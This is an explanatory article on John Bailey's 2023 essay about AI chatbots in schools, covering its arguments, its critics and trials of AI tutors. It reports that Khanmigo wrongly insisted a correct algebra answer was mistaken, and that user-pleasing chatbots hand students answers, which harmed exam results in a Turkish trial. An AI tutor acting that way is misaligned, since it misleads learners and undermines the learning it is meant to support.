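# John Bailey's 2023 Education Next Essay "AI in Education"

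## The essay and the case it makes

*AI in Education* (2023), by John Bailey, is an essay on what ChatGPT and similar chatbots could do for schools. It appeared in the Fall 2023 issue of *Education Next*, an education policy journal based at the Harvard Kennedy School. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, so American schools were starting their first full school year with it. Bailey, a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argued that this software was fundamentally different from the technology schools had bought before, and that it could give students a tutor and teachers an assistant at very little cost. He also listed possible harms. Much of the essay explains what the software is and how to use it. Education Next (2023) called it a "primer" and ranked it as the journal's most-viewed article of the year.

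Bailey had worked on school technology since the 1990s. He was Pennsylvania's first director of educational technology, according to an archived biography from the U.S. Department of Education, and helped design Link-to-Learn, the state's five-year, $200 million networking program. In January 2002 he took the equivalent federal job. *John Bailey*, a later profile from the Federation of American Scientists, also lists posts in the White House and the Commerce Department, at the Gates Foundation and at Jeb Bush's education foundation.

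Bailey also advises people who put money into the field. His author note in the journal mentions "entrepreneurs, policymakers, investors, and philanthropists" without naming any. *John Bailey*, his speaker profile for the ASU+GSV education-technology summit, names some of those he advises: the Walton Family Foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and Trustible.ai, an AI governance company. Readers may want to know about these ties, though they don't make his argument wrong. Bailey was fairly open about his past enthusiasm. In an Education Week (2023) interview published that September, he said he had been "guilty of contributing to the hype" over earlier products that then disappointed him.

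Bailey developed the thesis in public over the preceding months. In March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, he compared the moment to his first web browser and to the arrival of the iPhone, speaking to the education advocacy group 50CAN (*Interview with John Bailey*). He then wrote an article for the education news site The 74, which LA School Report reposted on June 5. Its headline, *The promise of personalized learning never delivered. Today's AI is different* (Bailey, 2023), is more or less the whole argument. The article has one paragraph on AI's limitations and no list of risks. (A reprint, Fast Company Middle East's *4 ways AI will transform personalized learning*, includes a disclosure that the Walton and Chan Zuckerberg organizations also fund The 74.) The *Education Next* essay is longer and considerably more measured. Bailey has kept to the thesis since, telling a Senate committee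 that AI "democratizes access to expertise itself" (*AI and the Future of Learning*, Bailey, 2025), and he was still writing on AI policy for AEI in late 2026 (*This Election Season, Data Centers Broke the Party Script*, Bailey and Torres, 2026).

### The librarian and the intern

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content in response to instructions. The most relevant kind here is the large language model, which developers train on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT runs on one. Bailey describes the training as a search across billions of sentences for patterns, such as which words usually go together, which topics appear together and what tone suits each occasion. OpenAI trained its GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

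A prompt is the user's instruction in ordinary language. The model composes its reply from patterns it has learned rather than looking up a stored one, so it can write a bedtime story about a particular child's hamster. It can also produce a sentence that fits those patterns but is false. When a model presents a false or invented statement as fact, this is usually called hallucination.

Bailey compares a search engine to a helpful librarian, who takes a question and points to existing sources. Generative AI is "more akin to a competent intern", who produces new work when assigned a task. Like an intern, a chatbot produces poor work from vague instructions, so the more context a prompt contains, the better. He suggests first giving the chatbot a role, such as a skilled teacher or copy editor, and then the task.

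Bailey's second comparison changed over time. In March, talking to 50CAN, he described "an analyst in your pocket" and a 22-year-old teaching assistant fresh out of college. In his article for The 74, he called the chatbots "skilled graduate research assistants". By the fall he was calling them interns. This looks like a demotion, and a useful one, because readers know that someone has to check an intern's draft before it goes out. Much of what Bailey later says about errors depends on that assumption.

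### Why this technology and not the last ones

Bailey makes his main argument late in *AI in Education*, under the heading "Why AI Is Different" in the online edition. He first concedes to sceptics that forecasters promised in turn that television, the computer and the internet would transform education, and that the results fell short each time. In his article for The 74, he had already said the same of personalized learning, the older aim of using software to fit the content and pace of lessons to each student.

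Bailey expects better results from AI than from earlier inventions because those spread access to content, while AI can perform tasks. A school with an internet connection has far more to read and watch, but a student or teacher still has to do all the work of turning it into a lesson. AI, he writes, is "democratizing a kind of machine intelligence." It can draft the lesson or explain it again to someone who missed the point. He told Education Week, "Rather than simply expanding resources, it expands human capabilities."

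Bailey supports this claim with three others. First, cost was little barrier, since nearly anyone with a phone and an internet connection could already use such an assistant, although the stronger version of ChatGPT required a paid account, as he notes elsewhere in the essay. Second, chatbots are easy to use. Earlier software required users to learn menus or build formulas, whereas a chatbot needs only a request in everyday words. Third, the technology was improving quickly. GPT-3.5 scored in the 10th percentile on the bar exam, and its successor, GPT-4, scored in the 90th. GPT-3.5 had trouble with some basic mathematics, GPT-4 had less, and an add-on from the mathematical software company Wolfram had, in Bailey's view, "nearly erased the remaining limitations". He had concluded in The 74 that "this is the worst these AI technologies will be".

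Bailey was right about what the software can do, and if anything cautious, but his evidence doesn't show what students learn when they use it. When Education Week asked him whether any rigorous studies had tested AI tutors, he replied that there hadn't been time, which was fair enough in September 2023. He pointed instead to the models' exam results and a Wharton study in which they beat MBA students at generating creative ideas. But a model that can pass an exam can't necessarily teach someone else to pass it. It can also do a student's assignment, in which case the student learns little.

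Bailey doesn't discuss here why the earlier technologies failed, though he comes close to it at the end of the essay. If they failed because they could do too little, a more capable machine could solve the problem. But if schools carried on as before with a new device in the room, or students didn't much want to use it, limited capability was never the main problem.

### A tutor in one paragraph of English

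Bailey's best example is a tutoring program that anyone can set up by typing a prompt. He imagines a teacher who wants a tutor for any subject, grade and language, with examples that suit each student's interests. A sidebar in Education Next gives the prompt, which assigns the chatbot a role ("You are the StudyBuddy, an adaptive tutor"). It tells the chatbot to ask about the student's interests, teach a short lesson on the basics of a subject, and give a multiple-choice or short-answer quiz. The chatbot should then grade the reply and explain the correct answer. It should move to the next lesson if the student was right, or explain the same concept again in simpler language if the student was wrong.

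Suppose a student picks fractions and mentions basketball. The chatbot might explain a fraction as the number of shots made over the number taken, then ask which record is better, 3/4 or 5/8. If the student answers 3/4, the next lesson might be on adding fractions. If the student answers 5/8, the chatbot explains why 3/4 is larger and starts over with simpler words and perhaps an easier pair of numbers.

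Before students could use older teaching software, someone had to write the lesson, the questions, the remedial version for students who got them wrong, and the code that sent each student to the right material. Tailoring examples to each student's interests, such as basketball or horses, would have multiplied the work. Here the model generates everything during the lesson from "just a few lines of English language as a command". Bailey calls the result "serviceable" but not perfect. In March he had made a cruder version with four prompts on the free ChatGPT. He told 50CAN then that such a tutor should never replace in-person tutoring for some children, but might be "a good bridge solution" where human tutors are hard to find.

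The StudyBuddy prompt is a striking demonstration of how easy it had become to make a tutoring program, but it leaves many questions about teaching unanswered. One right answer to a two-way choice is weak evidence that a student understands fractions. The prompt contains no syllabus, so the model chooses what comes next. The model also does the grading, and if it marks a right answer wrong, the only person there to notice is a student who doesn't yet know the subject. StudyBuddy also explains the correct answer after the student has had just one try, whereas another prompt in the same sidebar sets up a Socratic tutor that only asks questions and must never give the answer. The two prompts reflect quite different ideas about how people learn, and Bailey doesn't choose between them.

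Bailey suggests a way for teachers to keep the output closer to good evidence. The teacher first asks the model to read and summarize a practice guide from the What Works Clearinghouse, the federal service that reviews education research. In a second prompt, the teacher asks for classroom activities based on the guide's recommendations. Because the teacher has picked the source, less of the content is left to the model.

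### Assistants for four kinds of people

Bailey sorts the possible uses of AI by who they help. Students could get tutors, feedback on their writing, translation if they are still learning English, and perhaps lessons adapted to a disability. Teachers could get drafts of lesson plans, worksheets and quizzes, and versions of the same material at different levels. He hopes teachers will give the hours they save on chores to their students.

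The other two roles are new since the article for The 74. Parents can have a chatbot write to the school district about an individualized education plan, which sets out the services a child with a disability will receive in an American school. Bailey told Education Week about a mother who usually relied on a lawyer for this. He asked her to email him what she would have asked the lawyer to do, pasted it into ChatGPT, and got "a pretty incredible first draft" with an assertive tone. School administrators can use the software to write newsletters, plan bus schedules and analyze survey comments. Bailey had it rewrite a sample letter to parents from Missouri's education department, and it also corrected the typos.

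These uses are mostly writing tasks, and in most of them an adult who knows roughly what the result should look like reads it before anyone acts on it. The tutor is the exception, which is a problem for the essay's case because most of the benefits it promises depend on the tutor.

Few teachers were doing any of this yet. Bailey cites a poll by the research firm Morning Consult for EdChoice, a group that promotes school choice, which found that 60 percent of teachers had heard of ChatGPT, 14 percent had used it in their free time, and "just 13 percent" had used it at school. He misread the last number slightly, and the essay's figures contain at least one other error. EdChoice's *Teachers and K-12 Education* (2023) reports the answers of 961 teachers polled between April 26 and May 6. They could say they had used ChatGPT in their free time (14 percent), at school (13 percent), in both places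 (9 percent) or never (59 percent). Those answers add up to 95 percent, so they must be separate groups, and about 22 percent of teachers had used it at school, including those who had used it in both places.

Other polls found higher use. Prothero (2023), in *More Teachers Are Embracing ChatGPT. Students?*, reported a survey for the Walton Family Foundation from that June and July in which 40 percent of teachers said they used ChatGPT at least once a week, compared with a quarter of students aged 12 to 18. Bailey advised the foundation and had discussed one of its earlier surveys in March, but his essay cites the lower figure. He didn't expect most people in schools to use chatbots directly. He thought they would encounter AI in products they already had, such as Google Classroom, or through tutors that Khan Academy and Duolingo were building on GPT-4 with extra safeguards for students.

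### Six risks, and one flaw that he files elsewhere

Students might use AI to cheat, Bailey writes, and those who do may never learn the material. A model can pick up political biases from its training data, as well as biases about how to teach, which he thinks people mention too rarely. Companies might store what students and teachers type, so he says teachers should keep names, grades and health records out of public chatbots. Children might spend less time with classmates and teachers, or turn to chatbots in place of friends. People might also rely on AI for thinking they should do themselves. Students could stop practicing critical thinking, and teachers could accept the first lesson plan it produces. Not every student has a device and an internet connection, so AI could widen the achievement gap between richer and poorer students.

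Bailey discusses accuracy before this list rather than in it, once where he explains how the models work and again in his advice on prompts. He treats inaccuracy as a flaw that supervision can manage. AI "does commit occasional errors", as interns do, so people must check its output. He adds that this checking gives the system feedback in real time, and that over time it can "significantly minimize its error rate". That second claim is doubtful as it stands, because a teacher who corrects a chatbot changes only the rest of that conversation. Unlike an intern, who would remember the correction, the underlying model stays the same until the company retrains it, so the next teacher may well meet the same mistake.

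The larger problem is that the remedy for error depends on people staying alert, and one of the six risks is that they won't. Bailey had told 50CAN in March that a busy teacher might hand over a task, skip the check and spread wrong information through a classroom, and in September he spoke of the danger that users would "fall asleep at the wheel". But in the essay he discusses hallucination and overreliance pages apart, and he never asks what happens to hallucinations when people rely on AI too much to check its work.

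Bailey replies that many of these risks "are not new or unique to AI". Schools once banned calculators and cellphones, largely over cheating, and state legislators had already introduced hundreds of bills on student privacy. Existing textbooks and materials are rarely reviewed for racial or political bias, so it seems odd to demand such a review of AI alone. The point about textbooks is good, but the reply leaves the other three risks largely unanswered. AI can also make an old problem like cheating worse, because it can write a student's history essay and a calculator can't.

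Bailey takes his guiding principle from the federal Education Department's May 2023 report, which asked schools to keep "humans in the loop", especially when AI informs a decision. *Teachers Must Be Central to Unlocking How AI Can Improve Learning* (Klein, 2023) highlights the report's image of a future "more like an electric bike and less like robot vacuums", meaning that people still steer the technology.

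Bailey considers the report "guidance at best" and wants lawmakers to set clearer rules, but he mostly raises questions about what those rules should be. He asks whether the government should license or certify AI systems, whether one agency should oversee AI or each sector should oversee its own, how student privacy law should change, and what companies must disclose about their training data. He does want stricter rules for high-stakes uses, such as grading a test that decides a student's admission, than for low-stakes ones, such as drafting a sample lesson. He also warns that broad mandates could slow innovation.

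### "Incremental improvements at best"

"AI in Education" opens by comparing the new chatbots to a magical talking book from Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*. Bailey concludes, however, that "Technology does not revolutionize education; humans do." He argues that people build the institutions that teach children, and the leaders of those institutions decide which tools to use and how. Until schools modernize to make room for what AI can do, he writes, "we should expect incremental improvements at best." He quotes Joel Rose, the head of the nonprofit New Classrooms, on the need to "redesign the student experience."

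This is in tension with the rest of the section. A few paragraphs earlier, Bailey gave the rapid improvement of the models as a reason to expect more from AI than from television. But if institutions are the obstacle, better models won't remove it, and the history of disappointment he began with seems relevant again. The two points are compatible if he means that AI, unlike earlier tools, makes a redesign of schooling worth attempting. He doesn't quite say that, and he doesn't describe a redesigned school.

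On policy, Bailey writes that education's collective ambition should not rest "solely or primarily on averting potential risks". He calls for a "game plan" that gets the best from the technology while keeping the best of human relationships. He told Education Week that policy conversations focused too much on minimizing harm and that, if anything, people might be underestimating AI.

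## How commentators received it and what sceptics answered

The essay quickly found a large audience, and nearly everyone who wrote about it liked it. When Education Next ranked it first on its list for 2023, the editors praised Bailey for dispelling some fears and voicing "much genuine excitement". The subject probably accounted for part of the traffic. An article in favor of using ChatGPT in writing classes came fourth on the same list, and an eighth grader's review of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, came sixteenth. Page views also don't measure how many readers Bailey persuaded.

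Frederick Hess called the essay a "must-read" when he interviewed Bailey for Education Week, and called Bailey "the individual I most trust to talk straight" about AI in schools. His one reservation was that the essay covered too much ground to go deep into practical suggestions. Paul Peterson, Education Next's senior editor, had Bailey on his podcast to discuss it, in an episode titled *Like a Very Smart, Eager-to-Please Intern*. The John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank in North Carolina, posted uncritical excerpts that included the poll figure on classroom use that Bailey had misread.

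Much of this praise came from people connected to Bailey or to the journal that published his essay. Hess directs education policy studies at AEI, where Bailey is a fellow, and signs his Education Next columns as an executive editor. The essay also quotes him on why technology disappoints when it ignores the relationships between adults and students. Peterson and the people who compiled the list worked for Education Next. Their praise may well have been sincere, but it is weak evidence of how the essay was received by people who didn't already know Bailey.

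Two other endorsements concern Bailey's earlier article for The 74, which made the argument more boldly and had only one paragraph on limitations. Joanne Jacobs (2023) summarized that article on her education blog in *This time it isn't hype*, published in May, months before the essay appeared. The Fordham Institute (2023), an education think tank, put Bailey on its year-end list of favorite reading for arguing that AI tools "will likely succeed where other technologies failed", which is almost exactly how he put it in The 74. The list is chronological, and his item is fourth of fifteen, which is early for a fall essay.

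Published rebuttals of the essay itself are hard to find. Critics mostly responded to the position it represents, and usually targeted Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, or Bill Gates. Both had promised more than Bailey did, so some of the criticism doesn't apply to him. Pointing out that the promised revolution hasn't arrived doesn't refute Bailey, who had written that unreformed schools should expect only incremental improvements.

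### A quotation that leads back to Bailey

The closest thing to a direct attack came in a 2025 newsletter by Anne Lutz Fernandez, a former high school English teacher. She objected to a claim by an unnamed "conservative think-tanker" that AI is "democratizing access to expertise". The words are from Michael Horn, who writes about education and co-hosts the podcast Class Disrupted. He was introducing an interview with Bailey and summarising what he called "John's big framing" (Horn, in *AI in Education Can Democratize Expertise*). Bailey makes the same point himself a few minutes later, saying that AI drives the cost of expertise "almost to zero". It therefore seems fair to treat her criticism as an answer to Bailey's argument, though not to his wording.

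Lutz Fernandez replies that the internet also gave people wide access to disinformation, and that chatbots can replace habits a democracy needs, such as questioning and checking sources. Her argument about inequality is more damaging to Bailey's case. Bailey worries that poorer children won't have a device, while she worries that they'll be given one in place of a person. Drawing on *The Last Human Job* by the sociologist Allison Pugh, she expects schools that can't find enough tutors to accept chatbots as "better than nothing", while richer families go on paying for human experts.

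Whether that happens depends on what the chatbot replaces. A child who would otherwise have had no tutor loses nothing by getting a mediocre one, unless the school then uses the chatbot as a reason not to hire anybody. Jacobs's post cites the computer scientist Peter Stone, who saw no danger of AI beating individual attention from a human teacher but thought it might be much better than no teacher, or than one with far too many students.

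### Riley's pen and crayon

Benjamin Riley runs Cognitive Resonance, a venture that aims to improve public understanding of human cognition and generative AI. In Education Next's *Generative AI in Education* (2024), he argues that large language models lack what cognitive scientists call theory of mind, the capacity to ascribe mental states to oneself and others, because they only predict which text should come next. People imagine that the models have minds because the exchange feels like a conversation. Teachers rely on theory of mind constantly. When a student gives a wrong answer, the teacher guesses what misconception led to it, or what the student already knows and is trying to apply, and then chooses an explanation to suit.

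Riley tried a small algebra problem on Khanmigo. A pen and a crayon together cost $2.50, and the crayon costs $2 less than the pen. If P is the price of the pen, then P + (P − 2) = 2.50, which simplifies to 2P − 2 = 2.50, so the pen costs $2.25 and the crayon 25 cents. Riley simplified the equation correctly, but Khanmigo hinted that he had made a mistake. He defended his reasoning several times, and Khanmigo kept hinting without ever identifying the supposed error. Riley was sure of his answer, but an eighth grader new to algebra might have given up a right answer for a wrong one, which Riley calls "anti-learning".

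The algebra example is now the weaker part of Riley's argument. Bailey told the Senate in October 2025 that GPT-5 had scored 85 percent on PhD-level science questions, where GPT-4 had barely beaten random guessing two years earlier. A model that capable will seldom get 2P − 2 wrong. Riley expected to be accused of cherry-picking, and admitted that nobody had good data on how often Khanmigo made such errors.

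But solving the equation is a different skill from working out why a student can't, and stronger models don't automatically have it. Riley's account of how the software works doesn't settle the matter either. A tutor that reliably spotted the right misconception would be useful whether or not it had anything like a theory of mind, so somebody has to measure how often it does. Riley also wrote that there was "zero rigorous evidence" that the tools improved learning at scale. Bailey had more or less conceded this to Hess the year before, when he said there hadn't been time for such studies. They drew opposite conclusions from the same gap: Riley wanted schools to slow down, and Bailey wanted them to experiment. (Riley later repeated his case on the podcast that had hosted Bailey, in MarketScale's *AI in the Classroom*.)

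### Warner's teaching machines

In *AI Tutors*, published in *Education Next*'s Winter 2025 issue, Bailey and John Warner took opposite sides on Khan's book *Brave New Words*, which predicts that AI will give every student an affordable personal tutor. Warner, who taught writing for more than twenty years, argues mostly from history. In the 1920s and 1930s, Sidney Pressey tried to build an "Automatic Teacher" that rewarded correct answers with candy. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had trained pigeons, took up the idea in the 1950s. More recently, Rupert Murdoch lost $1 billion on the company Amplify, and IBM spent five years on a tutor built on its Watson system before dropping it in 2017.

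Warner thinks these projects failed because they shared a model of learning, which Khanmigo also uses. The designers map the skills that students need and how they connect. A test places each student on the map. The software then offers a suitable lesson, gets the student to do it, measures what they now know, moves them along the map and starts again. Warner objects that learners don't follow such a route. They jump ahead, go sideways or spin in circles, and one wrong answer can have many causes. When he asked his own students "Does that make sense?", they often said yes even though their faces showed that it didn't.

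The StudyBuddy prompt in Bailey's essay closely follows the second half of Warner's loop, but it lacks the map. However, a student can interrupt a chatbot, ask about something else and get a sensible reply, which was impossible with Pressey's or Skinner's machines. Warner's complaint about fixed routes therefore applies better to the older software than to a chatbot.

Warner's strongest point is about whether students will do the lessons. Satya Nitta, who led IBM's tutoring project, said afterward that the team had missed the importance of engagement. Warner adds what the education writer Laurence Holt named "the 5 percent problem", that very few students use online math programs as much as their makers recommend. He also cites a Gallup survey on what got students excited about learning. Sixty percent chose a teacher who made the subject exciting, while 23 percent chose a lesson that used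 technology, the second-lowest answer on the list. The survey asked about technology in general and didn't measure what students would think of a really good AI tutor, but it gives little reason to assume they would rush to use one.

In *Does Anyone Really Want Tech-Enabled ‘Personalized Learning’?*, Larry Ferlazzo (2026) published a broader version of this objection by Michael Pershan, a math teacher. Pershan points out that the richest families could hire brilliant tutors and skip school, yet they send their children to ordinary classrooms with other children. He argues that most parents value the social side of school and aren't looking for faster academic progress, so personalized instruction would stay unpopular "even with perfect technology".

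If Pershan is right, the rapid improvement of the models, Bailey's favorite evidence, is irrelevant. But Pershan himself says the same rich families also hire tutors. Their choices are evidence against replacing the classroom, which Bailey never proposed, and not against extra help in the evening.

Warner also rejects the idea that planning lessons and grading are chores for a machine to take over. A writing teacher who grades an essay learns what the student understood and how the student got there, which helps the teacher decide what to teach next. He compares handing over grading to a football coach knowing the score without watching the game. He also objects to instant feedback, which Khan advertises as a benefit. Writing is slow because the writer is thinking, he argues, and his whole comment on a draft was sometimes "Not soup yet." A program that hurries a student toward a finished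 assignment may remove the part that teaches anything.

Bailey's list of uses groups lesson plans, quizzes and student feedback with newsletters and bus schedules. This is a problem because a school may lose something when a teacher stops reading essays, even if the machine grades them accurately, while it loses nothing when a principal stops drafting newsletters by hand.

### Bailey's replies

In his half of the forum, Bailey answers sceptics in general rather than Warner point by point. He calls it "shortsighted" to dismiss the technology for its current limits when the models are improving so fast, and suggests that some critics had tried only the free ChatGPT of 2023. This turned out to be a good reply to complaints about arithmetic, but it is much weaker against Warner, who sees the main obstacle as students not doing the work.

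Bailey hopes that voice and tone will help AI tutors engage students. A tutor that can detect frustration in a student's voice could slow down or offer encouragement, and he cites research in which people rated AI replies as more empathetic than human ones. He admits that this could work too well, and mentions OpenAI's warning that users might become emotionally reliant on a humanlike voice. Bailey and Warner both cite Gallup surveys, sponsored by the Walton Family Foundation, which found that many students are bored at school. Bailey concludes that schools urgently need to try something new, while Warner concludes that students need more attention from people.

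Bailey also argues that poor prompts explain some of the poor output, and that adding examples or splitting a problem into smaller steps can improve it a great deal. That is true, but it weakens part of the essay's appeal, which was that anyone could use a chatbot in everyday words. A twelve-year-old stuck on fractions isn't going to write a careful prompt, so the teacher or the company that makes the tutor has to write it.

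Bailey's best reply is that critics compare AI with an ideal classroom. He cites a RAND study that found teachers often get ideas from sites such as Pinterest and Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace for lesson plans, and adds that the material there is often poor. Only about a third of teachers used even one English curriculum that matched their standards. Early results from human tutoring had also been hard to repeat on a larger scale. He writes that AI would be worthwhile even if it only moved teachers to better materials.

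On Horn's podcast a few months later, however, he gave a reason to doubt that it would. Tired teachers tend to take whatever is fastest, which is why they use Pinterest, and he feared that AI would make this worse. A teacher who asks a chatbot for a third-grade reading lesson does not know whether the lesson reflects the research on reading or fits the school's curriculum.

In the same interview he said that the first benefits would be in office work and tools for teachers, and that products for students would follow over two to five years. The later group included the AI tutor, which had been the most striking example in his essay. He called a tutor that hallucinates in the middle of a lesson "high risk".

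Bailey ends his answer to the sceptics with a list of studies, several of which report large gains from AI tutors. One of them, from Turkey, found that students did worse once they lost access to the chatbot.

### The Senate testimony

Bailey was still making the same central argument when he testified before the Senate education committee on October 9, 2025, more than two years after the essay. His opening section reuses the heading "Why AI Is Different". He still says that AI tutors can explain fractions through sports, cooking or music, and that teachers can save time on paperwork and spend it with students. In 2023 he compared AI to an intern, but he now expects AI agents, which he compares to employees who receive a goal and work out the steps themselves. He imagines a fourth-grade teacher with a team of them, one designing the reading lesson, another adapting it for weaker and stronger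 readers, and another checking it against state standards.

The warnings in Bailey's testimony are much fuller than those in the essay, which gave overreliance one paragraph. In the testimony, he explains how overreliance does harm. Students who hand a chatbot their "productive struggle", the effort they would put into a task that is hard but within their reach, skip the practice that fixes knowledge in long-term memory. He told the senators that a tutor which gives correct answers "while undermining learning habits does more harm than good". His own StudyBuddy prompt, which explains the answer after the student has tried once, would have trouble meeting this standard.

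Bailey concludes that companies must align AI "not just for safety, but for learning". He means that a system should do what helps a student learn, which may differ from what the student would like. A model trained to please users will tend to give the answer when a question would teach more. He cites Google's LearnLM, a model adapted for education that can follow an instruction not to give the answer away, as a promising start.

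He also asked the government to help develop tests of how well AI teaches, since existing tests mostly measure its knowledge. Such tests could check whether an AI tutor recognises that a student who writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 is adding the tops and bottoms of the fractions separately, or treats the answer as a slip. They could also check whether it responds differently to "this is hard" after thirty seconds and after ten minutes of real effort. Riley raised very similar questions. Bailey doesn't share Riley's view that the software is incapable of passing, but in making his proposal he conceded that nobody yet had a good way to check.

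In the essay, Bailey had asked how much companies should disclose. He now wanted the law to require developers of widely used systems to publish their model specifications, the documents that set out how a system should behave. He mentioned in passing that he sits on the board of Zearn, a math program he was recommending to the committee.

### Doubts among colleagues

Hess, who had warmly recommended the essay, became more cautious about students' use of AI. In *Of AI and Our Desire to Believe the Kids are Alright*, a reply to an *Atlantic* article by the linguist John McWhorter, he praises Bailey's "deeply informed, practical sense of AI's possibilities" but insists that young people should master skills and knowledge offline before they lean on AI. Bailey's essay had used calculators to show that schools get over their fears of new devices, but Hess uses them to argue that the order matters,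 since a student may use a calculator once she can do the computation herself. He wants students to read and write essays without AI because that is how they learn to think.

Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, Hess (2026) writes in *Hot Takes on AI and Education* that "the jury is out" on the tutoring claim. He finds the case compelling because good human tutors are scarce and expensive, but he remembers earlier models that looked exciting and then disappointed. He is more hopeful that AI will save teachers time, though he has sat through dozens of sales pitches that promised this. He also sees a danger in letting AI draft individualized education plans, since teachers may have only a vague idea of what the polished documents contain.

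The American Enterprise Institute's *AI Has Come for K–12 Education* (2025) presents Bailey's case for AI tutors alongside a warning from his colleague Robert Pondiscio about the "illusion of learning" and a call from a former colleague, Andy Smarick, for a two-year moratorium on AI in public schools. It also cites a RAND survey in which 61 percent of parents and 55 percent of high school students agreed that more use of AI would harm students' critical thinking. Only 22 percent of school district leaders, who decide what schools buy, agreed.

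### Where the two sides part

By late 2025 Bailey and his critics agreed that a chatbot that does a student's thinking is bad for the student. They still disagreed about whether a well-designed tutor produces lasting learning. Bailey thought the early studies suggested it does and that better design would deal with the exceptions. A fair test has to examine students after they stop using the tutor, because a good score with the chatbot open may reflect the chatbot's work rather than what the student learned.

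They also disagreed about whether students would use such a tutor without being made to. Bailey expected conversation, voice and encouragement to succeed where older software had bored people. Warner and Pershan expected most students to ignore it, as they had ignored earlier ones. A trial can't show which view is right if it reports results only for the keenest users.

The dispute over teachers' time concerns both whether AI saves any and what teachers give up to get it. Bailey relies on surveys in which teachers estimate their own savings. Lutz Fernandez, in *Resisting AI Mania in Schools*, doubts such estimates, citing an experiment by the research group METR in which software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20 percent faster. The result may not apply to teachers today, because the experiment tested programmers using older tools, but it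 shows how wrong people can be about their own speed. Lutz Fernandez also suspects that schools would fill any hours saved with more students and duties.

The last disagreement is over whether better technology will reduce the problems of errors and unequal access. Bailey expected that better models would make fewer mistakes and that lower prices would bring expertise to people who never had it. His critics replied that tired teachers and beginners find mistakes harder to catch when they are rarer, and that cheap AI may widen the gap if poorer schools use it in place of teachers.

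## Whether AI tutors help students learn

Nobody had tested the AI tutors in Bailey's essay when he wrote it, as he admitted to Hess (2023) in *Skip the AI Hype*. Researchers have since run dozens of studies, with mostly encouraging results at first and mixed results later.

Most of the evidence below comes from randomized controlled trials, which assign people or classes to a treatment by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the treatment. Researchers usually report that difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

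By late 2024 Bailey had studies to cite, and he listed seven in his forum with Warner. Only four are separate trials of student learning, because two entries describe the same trial and two others didn't measure learning. The second entry describes a Harvard physics course in which students with an AI tutor made about double the learning gains. The fifth describes an unnamed trial in which students spent a median of 49 minutes with an AI tutor, against a 60-minute class, and 83 percent thought its explanations were at least as good as a human instructor's. All of these figures come from *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024). In one of the two entries that didn't measure learning, people rated GPT-4's replies to math mistakes, and the other concerned the quality of worksheets.

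### Three encouraging trials

Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested Rori, a math tutor on WhatsApp, in 11 schools in Ghana. Five schools, chosen at random, got Rori and six didn't. From February to August 2023, students in the Rori schools used it for two half-hour study periods a week, and everyone took the same 35-question test before and after. The Rori students improved by 5.1 questions and the others by 2.1, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Rori cost about $5 a student.

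That is a large effect, but the trial has problems. Rising Academies, which runs the schools, also created Rori and employs one of the researchers. Of the students who took the first test, 100 of 336 in the Rori schools and 60 of 301 in the comparison schools missed the second, and those students had scored lower on the first test than the ones who stayed. Henkel and colleagues argue that this can't affect the result because they compared each student's growth, but the missing students could still skew it if weaker students would also have grown less. Rori also takes students through a fixed curriculum of more than 500 short lessons, so the benefit may have come from an extra hour of guided practice rather than from the AI.

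The Harvard trial was shorter and had a cleaner design. Its 194 undergraduates each had one lesson at home with an AI tutor and one in a class built around active problem-solving, on surface tension one week and fluid flow the next. The median score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 with the class, so the gain with the tutor was more than twice as large. The instructors had written step-by-step solutions into the tutor's prompts so that it wouldn't have to work out the physics itself.

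The participants were Harvard students in a course they had chosen to take, and Kestin and colleagues tested them on each lesson soon after it ended. The researchers had 174 test results from the class but only 142 from students working at home. The trial shows that a carefully built tutor can introduce a topic well to able adults, but not whether an unmotivated twelve-year-old would finish the lesson or whether anyone remembered it months later.

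Tutor CoPilot, which Bailey lists first, helps human tutors rather than teaching students itself. During an online chat, a tutor can press a button to see suggested replies to a student's mistake. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which about half of 783 tutors had the button. The tutors worked with 1,013 children in grades 3 to 6 in a Southern school district (Bailey says 1,800). Over seven weeks, children whose tutors had the button were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short end-of-lesson quiz, and 9 points more likely if their tutor had a low rating.

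The researchers planned to use year-end math scores as their main outcome, but children kept switching between tutors with and without the tool, so they used the quizzes instead. They roughly estimate that a full year of CoPilot would raise year-end scores by 0.024 standard deviations, which is close to zero. CoPilot may still be worth buying at $20 a tutor, but the study supports using AI to help human tutors and provides little evidence about replacing them.

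### The Turkish experiment

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports the most informative early trial, which involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 percent of the semester's math. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took a closed-book exam on very similar ones.

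Only the practice period differed between classes. Some students had just their books and notes. Others also had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had a GPT-4 tutor with safeguards. The tutor's prompt included the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
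|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor with safeguards | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The chatbot scores here are the books-only group's average plus the effects that Bastani and colleagues estimated. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 13.7 points, or 48 percent of the books-only average of 28.4, and the tutor with safeguards raised them by 36.1 points, or 127 percent. On the exam, students who had practiced with the plain chatbot scored 5.4 points, or 17 percent, lower than students who had never had AI. The 0.4-point exam gap for the tutor with safeguards is too small to distinguish from zero.

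The safeguards prevented the harm, but students who used the safeguarded tutor were no better at solving the problems alone than those who used a textbook, even though the tutor had more than doubled their practice scores. Both groups of chatbot users misjudged the effect on their learning. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the safeguarded tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

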